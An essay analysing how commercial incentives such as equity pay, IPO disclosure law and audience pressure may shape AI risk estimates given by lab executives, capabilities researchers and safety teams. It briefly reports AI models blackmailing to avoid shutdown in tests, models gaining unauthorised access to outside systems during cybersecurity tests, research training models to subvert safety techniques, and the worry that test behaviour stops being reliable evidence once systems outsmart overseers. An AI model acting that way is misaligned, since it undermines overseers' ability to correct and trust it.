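# How commercial pressure shapes the AI risk statements of lab executives, capabilities researchers and safety teams

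## The three roles and what it means for a risk estimate to be distorted

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who work at them often say publicly how likely they think AI is to cause a catastrophe. An estimate of the chance of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe is called p(doom). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The same article gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, and as much as 20% for Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI.

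Many readers discount risk estimates from lab employees because these employees make their living from AI. Readers disagree about whether that financial interest pushes the estimates up or down. When an Anthropic safety researcher gave a high estimate in September 2026, weeks before the company's expected share sale, Axios reported that commentators mostly saw it as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing".

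A risk statement here is any public or recorded claim about how likely or how serious harm from AI is, with or without a number. Which way a job pushes such statements is a separate question from how far it moves them, because an incentive can point clearly in one direction and still have almost no effect.

### What each group does and whom it answers to

Executives are the chief executives, founders and senior officers who speak for the company, raise money, deal with governments and decide when a model goes on sale. In most companies they answer to a board that the shareholders elect, but the two largest independent labs are governed differently. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator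 before it sells shares to the public, describes a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees that elects most of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Outside shareholders will therefore have little voting power, though their trading will set the share price. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. At OpenAI a nonprofit foundation controls the business. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the foundation's own interest in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, so the foundation also has a large financial stake in commercial success.

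Capabilities researchers make the models more powerful. Some work on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Others work on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The sample projects in one Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, include spreading training jobs across thousands of processors and comparing how efficiently different model designs use computing power. Another, *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*, includes a warning about on-call duty, long days during model launches, and problems to fix on evenings and weekends. These researchers answer to technical managers, and they succeed when training runs finish and the next model outperforms the last.

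The safety team studies, tests or reduces the dangers of the company's models. Much of its work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) describes a job that includes training models to subvert the company's safety techniques, to test how well they work. These experiments inform the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The team reports to the leaders whose products it examines. A worrying result can delay a launch and also strengthen the case for a bigger safety team.

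### The stake they share

The job advertisements suggest that safety staff, like capabilities researchers, have a financial interest in the company's success. The San Francisco alignment post pays $350,000 to $500,000 a year, the pretraining post $350,000 to $850,000, and the pretraining scaling post $315,000 to $560,000. The capabilities posts have higher maximum salaries, though the advertisements may cover different levels of seniority.

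Salary also matters less than equity. The scaling advertisement lists equity (shares or rights to shares) as part of total pay for full-time employees. Anthropic uses the same sentence in an advertisement for an alignment post in London with a salary of £250,000 to £270,000. Anthropic's 2024 advertisement for an alignment post, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, called equity "a major component of the total compensation".

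OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million each, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026) reported in *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* that about £87 million of this was wages and £168 million was share awards, so close to two thirds of pay was equity. The average covers every kind of employee and doesn't show how unevenly the awards may be distributed.

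Staff have already turned much of this paper wealth into cash. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic employees had sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had bought back $7 billion of shares from employees. A stock market listing would give Anthropic's staff another chance to sell, as *Anthropic files for IPO* (Tom's Hardware) points out.

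Some employees give their shares away. The 2024 alignment advertisement offered to match donations of up to half of an employee's equity grant three to one. Donors give up the personal gain from those shares, but they still have a reason to want a high share price because it makes their gift larger.

All three groups usually have a financial interest in the company doing well. Founders hold far larger stakes than junior engineers, but merely having a stake cannot explain why one group gives higher risk estimates than another. The explanation has to come from the other pressures on each group. Executives speak to investors, customers and legislators who may act on what they hear. Capabilities researchers who give a high estimate are passing judgement on their own daily work. Safety staff depend on other people taking the danger seriously, inside a company trying to ship products.

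### People who fit two groups

The three roles overlap, especially at the top. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was previously OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, while her brother Dario ran research there, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Two other co-founders are known for their research, Jared Kaplan on how models improve with scale and Chris Olah on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. Both commented on an internal memo by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that he later adapted for the public as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board and safety committee in September 2026.

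A job title also doesn't determine a person's opinion. Jacob Coxon was a capabilities researcher, but he resigned from Anthropic that same month with a warning about extinction. He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026).

A workable rule is to classify each statement by the job the speaker held at the time, and to count founders as executives even if they also do research, because they speak for the company and share in its controlling vote. The rule is crude because someone who moves from a safety post to the company's presidency brings beliefs that the new job did not create.

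### Present models and future systems

Many lab statements that seem to contradict each other are about different AI systems. Companies' own risk reports assess present-model risk, which is the risk from models that exist now. Most p(doom) figures concern future-system risk, which comes from much more capable systems that nobody has built yet.

Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but stresses that current models pose little risk, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. In his memo, he argues that people can still read and check what a current model did, so they can notice and correct misbehaviour. That check fails with a system smarter than its overseers, and good behaviour in tests becomes weak evidence of how the system behaves elsewhere.

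Hubinger also gives each cause its own probability. In early 2024 he saw a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would bring out a harmful "persona" already latent in the model. He gave the highest figure, 20–25%, to the danger from training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because such tasks reward gathering resources and influence. By late 2025 he had lowered the pretraining estimate to 1–5%, after much larger models had shown no sign of the problem. He still considered training on long real-world tasks the most worrying cause, since labs had done little of it and so had learned little about the danger.

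Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, is more optimistic but makes the same distinction. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that simple fixes cut one kind of misconduct in tests, including blackmail to avoid shutdown, to roughly zero in models from Sonnet 4.5 onward. But he says the problem of aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is unsolved. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple also finds current models better aligned than he expected, yet the lower end of his range for existential risk is 5%.

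Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, and a 20% chance that it then kills everyone. Their ten-year risk estimate is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, even if they think the model on sale today could not hurt anybody.

The distinction may not stay clear for long. Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). If the dangerous system is one or two releases away, a reassuring statement about the current release will soon be out of date.

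Two p(doom) figures may also describe different events. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes that people survive, and Hubinger's figure has a ten-year limit that others lack. *Varieties of Doom* criticises the word "doom" for conflating different outcomes and the different routes to them. A gap between two speakers' figures is evidence about the effect of their jobs only if both were answering roughly the same question.

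### Three parts of a statement

Once two people do mean the same event, it helps to split what each of them says into parts:

statement = belief the person would hold without the job + belief shift + reporting shift

Belief shift is the change in a person's sincere belief that comes from holding the job. Reporting shift is the gap between what the person believes and what they tell a given audience. For example, an engineer who would have put the risk at 15% in another career might believe it is 12% after two years at a lab, and tell a journalist 10%. Her belief shift is −3 percentage points, her reporting shift is −2, and her distortion, the sum of the two, is −5.

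People also learn about risk by working at a lab. If the engineer lowered her estimate because she saw strong unpublished test results, it would be odd to call that change a distortion. The fair comparison is with the estimate she would give if she had the same evidence but not the job, which nobody can observe.

Selection can make groups differ in their views of AI risk before their members start work. People who think AI is very dangerous may seek out safety work or refuse to join a lab at all. Employers also select, as when Anthropic's alignment job advertisement asks for some familiarity with safety research. Selection does not count as distortion, because these people would have held the same beliefs anyway.

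The difference between two groups' average statements is the sum of their differences in all three parts. In both invented cases below, the safety team says 20% and the capabilities researchers say 8%.

| Percentage points | Safety, case A | Capabilities, case A | Gap, case A | Safety, case B | Capabilities, case B | Gap, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief without the job | 19 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
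| Belief shift | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Reporting shift | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Statement | 20 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

In case A, selection accounts for 10 of the 12 points, so the groups would have differed by that much even if none of their members had ever worked at a lab. In case B, the groups would otherwise have been only 2 points apart, and their jobs account for the rest of the gap. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases using a survey that records only the statements.

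Comparing colleagues with each other would also miss any distortion that affects both groups equally. If share ownership lowered everyone's stated figure by 5 points, the gap between the groups would still be 12. Detecting that shift would require a comparison with people outside the companies.

### Points or odds

Which group's estimates are most distorted can depend on how you measure the change. Suppose an executive's job moves their risk estimate from 5% to 2%, and a safety researcher's job moves theirs from 20% to 30%. The researcher's estimate has moved further in percentage points (10 against 3), but the executive's has changed by a larger factor (2.5 against 1.5).

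Statisticians often measure such changes in log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. The executive's odds fall from 1:19 to 1:49, a factor of about 2.6, or 0.95 in log-odds. The researcher's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:7, a factor of about 1.7, or 0.54 in log-odds. This reverses the ranking, because the executive's change is now the larger of the two. It is equivalent to a fall from 20% to 8.8%.

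Log-odds measure how much evidence a change in an estimate would require. Justifying the executive's move would take evidence 2.6 times as likely in a world heading for safety as in one heading for catastrophe. Percentage points measure the change in expected harm, which a government needs to know when it decides how much a precaution is worth. But points make the distortion look small when someone's initial estimate is low, because a person at 5% cannot understate the risk by more than 5 points, however strong the pressure from their job.

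### Substitutes for the true probability

Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers use four substitutes for it, each of which reveals only part of the distortion.

The most direct check on reporting shift is to compare what the same person tells different audiences at about the same time, since their beliefs probably haven't changed in between. Amodei's 25% estimate is hard to square with Anthropic's share prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This comparison is suggestive at best, because a prospectus is a company's statement and many lawyers review it. A cleaner test would compare Hubinger's internal memo with its public version, line by line. Neither comparison can detect a belief shift, because that would affect everything a person says.

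Comparing lab staff with people who have similar training but no commercial stake, such as academics, can also reveal shifts in belief. But the two groups may have differed from the start, since some people may have turned down lab jobs because they already thought the risk was high. Outsiders may also have grants or reputations that depend on their own position.

Outside reviewers can examine the evidence behind a company's claim and reach their own judgement. This works best for present-model risk, where there is a model to test, but reviewers need access. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited by City AM.

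Finally, some claims can be checked against later events. In early 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about misbehaving models, and he now says the memo "didn't age well" because the problems proved easier to fix than he had feared. Collecting such near-term predictions and sorting them by role would show whether one group consistently errs in one direction. This would be weaker evidence about their p(doom) estimates, since a person can judge next year's models well and still be badly wrong about superintelligence.

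## The case that executives' statements are the most distorted

Executives discuss AI risk with more audiences than anyone else at a lab, and those audiences want different things from them. A pretraining engineer talks about the danger mostly with colleagues, while a chief executive may describe it within a few weeks to fund managers, senators, corporate customers, job candidates and a podcast host. If each audience rewards a different answer, executives' statements should be more distorted than other employees', and the direction of the distortion should change with the audience.

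Suppose a chief executive believes the risk is 15%. She leaves investors and customers with the impression that it is 10%, tells reporters 15%, tells recruits 18% and tells legislators 22%. Her errors of −5, −5, 0, +3 and +7 points average zero, but their average size, ignoring direction, is 4 points. A capabilities researcher who also believes 15% and tells everybody 13% is always 2 points off. Averaging the executive's statements to all five audiences would recover her belief exactly, but legislators who hear only the 22% can't do that.

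This argument assumes that each audience doesn't hear what executives tell the others, but when a famous executive gives an interview, it mostly reaches investors and legislators alike. Executives can't easily quote a 10% risk to one group and 22% to another, but they can choose when to raise the subject and which dangers to dwell on. So most of the variation should be in emphasis, which is harder to measure than a number.

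### What each audience rewards

| Audience | What the executive wants | Pull on the stated risk | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, in a sales pitch | Money at a high valuation | Mostly down | Danger suggests delays, lawsuits and regulation |
| Investors, in a prospectus | Protection from lawsuits | Up for severity, but towards silence on probability | Leaving out a risk can create liability |
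| Legislators and regulators | Rules that spare the company or bind its rivals | Up or down | It depends on whom the rule would bind |
| Customers | Contracts | Down for current models, sometimes up for AI in general | Buyers want a safe product from a careful supplier |
| Recruits | Scarce technical talent | Up, within limits | Worried researchers want an employer who shares their worry |
| Press and public | Attention and trust | Up or down | Alarm attracts coverage, then backlash |

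Founders have good reason to hide bad news from investors when no law punishes them for it. Choi and Spier (2026), in *Liability for Non-Disclosure in Equity Financing*, model an entrepreneur who knows more about her project than her investors do. Without the threat of a lawsuit, she hides bad news too often and pursues projects that leave society worse off. This general model of fundraising leaves out a peculiarity of AI. Warnings of danger can make a system sound powerful, since one that might overrun humanity could presumably also do a great deal of paid work. In the Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) writes that this combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

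When executives address legislators, their commercial incentive depends on the bill. A lab that wants licensing for powerful models, or limits on a foreign rival, gains from making the technology sound dangerous, while a lab facing an expensive audit requirement gains from playing down the danger. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 attempt at binding safety rules. But a lab can lobby against a bill without claiming that the risk is low. An executive can believe the danger is severe and still think a particular bill is useless, or not want to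 pay for it.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the country couldn't pause AI development because China wouldn't. An executive who needs the administration's goodwill has little to gain from telling it that the race is the problem.

Selling to customers gives executives a reason both to stress the dangers of AI and to play down those of their own models. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts businesses by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. That pitch works best if customers believe that AI in general is dangerous and that Anthropic's model is an exception. An executive can make both claims honestly, since one may concern future systems and the other current ones, but a customer may come away with a lower estimate of the overall danger than the executive holds.

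Recruits are probably the audience that most rewards a high risk estimate. Many of the people who can do alignment research are worried about AI, and they could work elsewhere. But too high an estimate would make the job look indefensible. *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a Semafor satire, illustrates the problem with a mock risk factor: employees who frighten the public on social media may bring political trouble, but they might leave if the company silenced them.

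Public alarm about AI can also hurt the companies developing it. Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. It also warned that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). This gives executives of a newly listed company a reason to speak more guardedly, and comparing their interviews before and after the listing would show whether they do.

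The law also limits how far a company can tailor its message. Several US states now require AI developers to send regulators reports on catastrophic risk. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, warns that if those reports differ from what a company tells investors or customers, it may face claims under both the AI laws and securities or consumer protection laws. Semafor reports that Cooley is working on OpenAI's stock market listing. The warning covers earnings calls, websites and marketing as well as formal filings, so executives have less freedom to contradict themselves than the table alone suggests.

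### Why a prospectus describes disasters without giving odds

The prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, must contain a section headed "Risk Factors". A US rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires the company to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. The section also protects the company. Cooley's *Risk Factors* explains that if the section described a danger, investors who later lose money will find it harder to argue that they weren't warned.

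The protection matters because the liability is strict. An investor who sues over a prospectus under Section 11 of the Securities Act must show that it contained a material misstatement or omission and that their shares can be traced to it. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, that they relied on the statement, or that it caused their loss. Badawi and Baker (2026), in *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, contrast this with the rule for annual reports, which requires an investor to prove all three.

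Lawyers therefore have more reason to include a risk than to leave it out. Listing one that never materialises adds only a paragraph, while omitting one that does can cost the company a great deal in court. Companies that point to a warning deep in a filing often lose the argument anyway, according to the financial columnist Levine (2026) in *Nobody Can Read the Prospectus*. But the warning still offers some protection, so risk sections grow.

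Extinction is an odd risk to disclose, because nobody would be left to sue. The securities lawyer Ervine (2026) made this point in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator’s ‘Judgment Day’?*, published in February, months before Anthropic's filing became public. But she thought that leaving extinction out would look strange when the companies' own chief executives had speculated about it. She searched existing filings and found that companies described AI's effects on society mainly as a threat to their reputations. Her reasoning suggests that lawyers include the extinction warning partly for consistency with what the executives have already said. The warning also covers lesser disasters, after which shareholders could still sue.

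The legal protections for forecasts don't reward a company for stating a probability. US law normally shields companies from lawsuits over forecasts if they label them as forecasts and add meaningful warnings. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* notes that Congress excluded IPOs from that protection. The law professor Amanda Rose told the securities regulator that the exclusion suppresses nearly all public disclosure of management's projections in IPOs. Companies can still use an older, judge-made defence called "bespeaks caution", which protects forward-looking statements accompanied by specific enough warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes it as an important defence when the statutory protection is unavailable. Generic warnings don't qualify, so companies have a reason to detail how things could go wrong, but they don't have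 to give odds.

A sentence such as "we put the chance of human extinction at 15%" would count as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court said that an opinion in a prospectus can create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false factual claim, or if it leaves out important facts about its basis. The last of these would be a serious problem for a p(doom) figure, because investors' lawyers could search for internal memos that gave a different number and ask why the company left them out. A statement that advanced AI "could" be catastrophic would be much harder to challenge on that ground.

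Badawi and Baker provide some evidence that vague wording is legally safer. They trained a language model to classify sentences in 17,276 annual reports from 2007 to 2021 as fact or opinion, counting statements with "may" or "could" as opinion. When companies put more factual language into their risk factors, their share prices tended to rise in the following weeks, but investors were more likely to sue them in later years. A guess about extinction seems unlikely to bring a similar rise in share price, because the gains followed statements that investors could verify.

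Companies sometimes face legal claims for leaving out a number. In February 2026 a federal court in New York allowed a claim against Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for vehicles, to proceed. Hesai had warned that its profit margins would fall as it sold more of its cheaper products, but it hadn't disclosed how much lower the margins on those products were. Katten advises companies to give investors a sense of scale whenever a risk is quantifiable. Because Hesai knew its own margins, the ruling is more relevant to figures that a lab has, such as how often its models misbehave in tests, than to the probability of an AI catastrophe, which nobody knows.

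Courts have also held, in recent cases against the exercise-bike maker Peloton and the toy company Funko, that a company can mislead investors by saying that something "may" happen when it already has. This gives an AI company a strong reason to disclose past incidents. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

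### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026 follows the pattern the law encourages. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes in full the prospectus's central sentence, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy.

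That is about as severe as a warning can be, but it commits Anthropic to very little, because it reports a worry without endorsing it and gives no probability or date. Mowshowitz complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He suspects Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

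The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing attracted more attention than its grammar. The section fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages in its filing, Ortutay reports. By Mills's count, Anthropic's section has 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Quantinuum's total suggests that length is a poor measure of how dangerous a company thinks its product is. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

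The SpaceX comparison is more useful for testing the legal explanation. Musk's public estimate of the risk is close to Amodei's, and the same securities law applies to both companies. Yet few companies, if any, had warned investors of possible human extinction before Anthropic did, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), so the law evidently leaves room for choice. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI is a smaller part of what its investors are buying. OpenAI would be a closer comparison, but it has no public prospectus yet.

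Anthropic did put numbers on some risks. It disclosed $750 billion in computing commitments, which investors need to know about if demand falls short. But a September draft of the prospectus did not reveal how much the company spends on safety research, although Anthropic had said that month that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. The prospectus also presents catastrophe as a business cost. For example, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti objects that the prospectus counts AI's potential harm to shareholders but ignores the harm to everyone else. This is a fair complaint about prospectuses, which exist to tell buyers how they might lose money. For the same reason, the lack of probabilities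 in the document reveals little about what Anthropic's executives believe.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion despite warning of existential risks in its prospectus. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17% on the first day of trading, November 19, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warning may have lowered the price somewhat, since nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without it, but it clearly didn't ruin the sale. This weakens the assumption that talking to investors about extinction costs a company a lot of money, at least when the warning appears in a legal document where they expect to read about possible disasters.

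### Amodei and Altman over the years

Comparing one executive's statements over time removes some of the differences between people, though it can't separate a change in belief from a change in candour. Amodei gave a range of 10–25% in a podcast interview in 2023 and 25% at an Axios event in September 2025. His estimate didn't fall, although Anthropic's valuation rose many times over between the two statements. But once reporters start to repeat a number, any reduction becomes a news story, so an executive who wants to sound more hopeful will find it easier to leave the number alone and change the subject.

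Amodei's emphasis changed. In October 2024 he published an essay on how well things could go with AI, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". In January 2026 he published another about the dangers, doubting whether society was mature enough to handle the power that AI would bring. That September he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He also wrote an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. Ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model.

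Amodei's warnings became more urgent just before Anthropic's biggest share sale, which doesn't fit a simple story of executives softening their warnings as the money grows. The timing is consistent with using fear as marketing, but AI capabilities were also advancing quickly that year, which would have made a sincere person more alarmed too. The release of the Opus model is better evidence about competitive pressure on Anthropic's actions than about whether Amodei believed what he wrote.

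Altman's record fits the softening story better. In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

In May 2023 Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read the 2015 sentence back to him, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said Altman still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that the technology could go "quite wrong". He didn't mention extinction. At the same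 hearing he proposed an agency to license powerful models, yet he described the danger more mildly than he had eight years earlier. An executive who exaggerated risk to win rules against competitors would have described it more strongly when asking for regulation.

In an interview shortly before the board briefly removed him in November 2023, Altman said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is disruption to jobs. When asked on Fox News about AI taking over, he said things didn't seem to be heading that way.

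Altman may really have become less worried. The systems of 2023 and 2024 mostly did what people asked of them, which few people could have counted on in 2015. His 2015 statements are also an imperfect baseline, because by that June he was assembling a lab whose appeal to donors and researchers depended on the danger of AI. The February post is a better baseline, since he wrote it before he had an AI company to promote.

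OpenAI's tone changed again in September 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His statement shows that a senior figure at a lab seeking investment could publicly question the pace of its main business, though it isn't evidence that Altman's own view changed.

### What executives say in private

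Private documents are a better check on sincerity, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some public. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. A month later he proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". These emails are consistent with what he was telling the public, which makes it less likely that his early warnings were a pose. However, they contain no probability estimate to compare with his later optimism.

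Altman had as much reason to sound worried about AI in an email to Musk as he did in public, because Musk was already alarmed about AI and rich enough to fund the lab. A note to someone with no money to give and no settled view would be stronger evidence of what Altman believed.

Other accounts of private conversations are second-hand. An employee at one leading lab told a journalist of discussing the question with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings" and usually finding the concern genuine. Jacob Coxon has claimed that executives soften their words in public. If both are right, founders' public warnings understate their fears, but neither claim comes with a record outsiders can check.

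In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He is angry at the companies for talking as though they could, but his best guess is that their motive is ideological. He thinks Altman, Amodei and many of their employees see themselves as bringing about something close to a new Messianic age. If he is right, their estimates may be badly wrong, but not because of commercial pressure.

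### Executives with other businesses to protect

Most leaders of the companies earning the most from AI have played down its dangers, which is evidence against the idea that predictions of doom sell AI. Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, grew roughly eightfold in market value in the two years after ChatGPT's release, to $3.4 trillion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that year that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical".

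Zuckerberg's private behaviour was consistent with that answer. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world. This is one of the few direct accounts of an executive trying to influence a risk statement for a commercial reason, and his aim was to play down the risk.

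The contrast makes it hard to believe that the whole industry profits from fear, but specialist labs still might. Nvidia sells to everyone and would lose from almost any limit on AI development, whereas a smaller lab that presents itself as unusually careful can cite the same danger as a reason to choose its products. Commercial incentives could therefore explain both Huang's microwave remark and Amodei's 25% estimate.

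Selection could also explain the differences between executives' statements. Anthropic's founders started the company largely because they thought AI was dangerous, whereas Huang spent decades selling graphics chips before the question came up. Their statements would probably have differed even if none of them had owned shares. Executives at the same company don't always agree either. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but Nadella did not.

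## The case that capabilities researchers understate the risk

Capabilities researchers speak to far fewer audiences than executives do, so they have less reason to adjust their wording to the listener. If their jobs distort what they say about risk, it should mostly be because the jobs change what they believe, rather than because they misreport their beliefs.

The argument that capabilities researchers understate the risk starts from the fact that they build the systems in question. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% has to accept that she may be helping to cause one. She also benefits from rapid progress, because each more powerful model brings her larger experiments, harder puzzles and more standing among other researchers. A slowdown would take much of this away, while a safety researcher would have at least as much to do as before.

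The pay is also exceptional. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Fortune (2026). That average includes non-technical staff such as lawyers and recruiters, but in August 2025 OpenAI gave one-time bonuses specifically to members of its research and engineering teams. Calcalist reports that some of these bonuses came to several million dollars.

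Founders still gain far more money from speed than capabilities researchers do. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the fortune of each Anthropic co-founder at about $19.9 billion. It is more plausible that capabilities researchers gain the most status and enjoyment from speed, because a chief executive can win admiration for restraint, but a pretraining engineer wins it mostly by making models that work.

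### How a convenient belief can be sincere

*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) offers an economic theory of how people come to believe what suits them without lying to anyone. It treats beliefs as goods that people get some benefit from. In its basic account, a person receives news, lives with a belief and acts on it for a while, and then learns the outcome. Someone who discounts bad news feels less dread in the meantime than someone who takes it at face value, but makes worse decisions and suffers the consequences of any mistakes later.

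People usually make this trade without noticing. They may avoid sources likely to bring bad news, or give too little weight to warnings that reach them. They may also treat their own behaviour as evidence. A researcher might reason, for example, that she wouldn't be doing this work if it were really dangerous.

Bénabou and Tirole describe two experiments in which people received feedback on how their IQ ranked against other participants'. The participants adjusted their beliefs roughly as they should have after good news, but too little after bad news. High intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from this kind of bias. In other studies, those who scored best on tests of numeracy and careful reasoning rationalised less than others on neutral questions, but more on politically charged ones such as climate change.

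The theory implies that people's beliefs are most distorted when being wrong does them little harm. A single vote almost never decides an election, for example, so a voter loses almost nothing by holding a mistaken political opinion. A capabilities researcher is in a similar position. The lab will train its next model whatever she thinks, but her opinion affects how she feels at work every day.

The pressure also grows with any stake a person can't easily sell. The more someone has invested in an asset that will be worth more if the news is good, the harder it is for them to accept bad news. Such assets include shares that staff can't yet sell and skills built over years of learning to train large models.

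### What a slowdown would cost one researcher

At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held stock worth an average of about $44 million each, by Fore's estimate. But at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) put the number at about 600, so a typical researcher probably held much less than the average.

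A hypothetical researcher with 120,000 shares would hold about $10 million in stock at the offer price. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. If she sold the first 10%, she would still have 108,000 shares, worth about $9 million. A slowdown in AI development that cut the share price by 30% would then cost her about $2.7 million.

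Now suppose the slowdown would also cut the chance of AI killing everyone from 10% to 9%. If she would pay $10,000 to reduce her own risk of death by one in 1,000, this cut is ten times as large and so worth about $100,000 to her. The loss on her shares is 27 times that amount. Someone this wealthy might pay more for safety, but even at $50,000 for each one in 1,000, the cut would be worth $500,000, less than a fifth of the loss.

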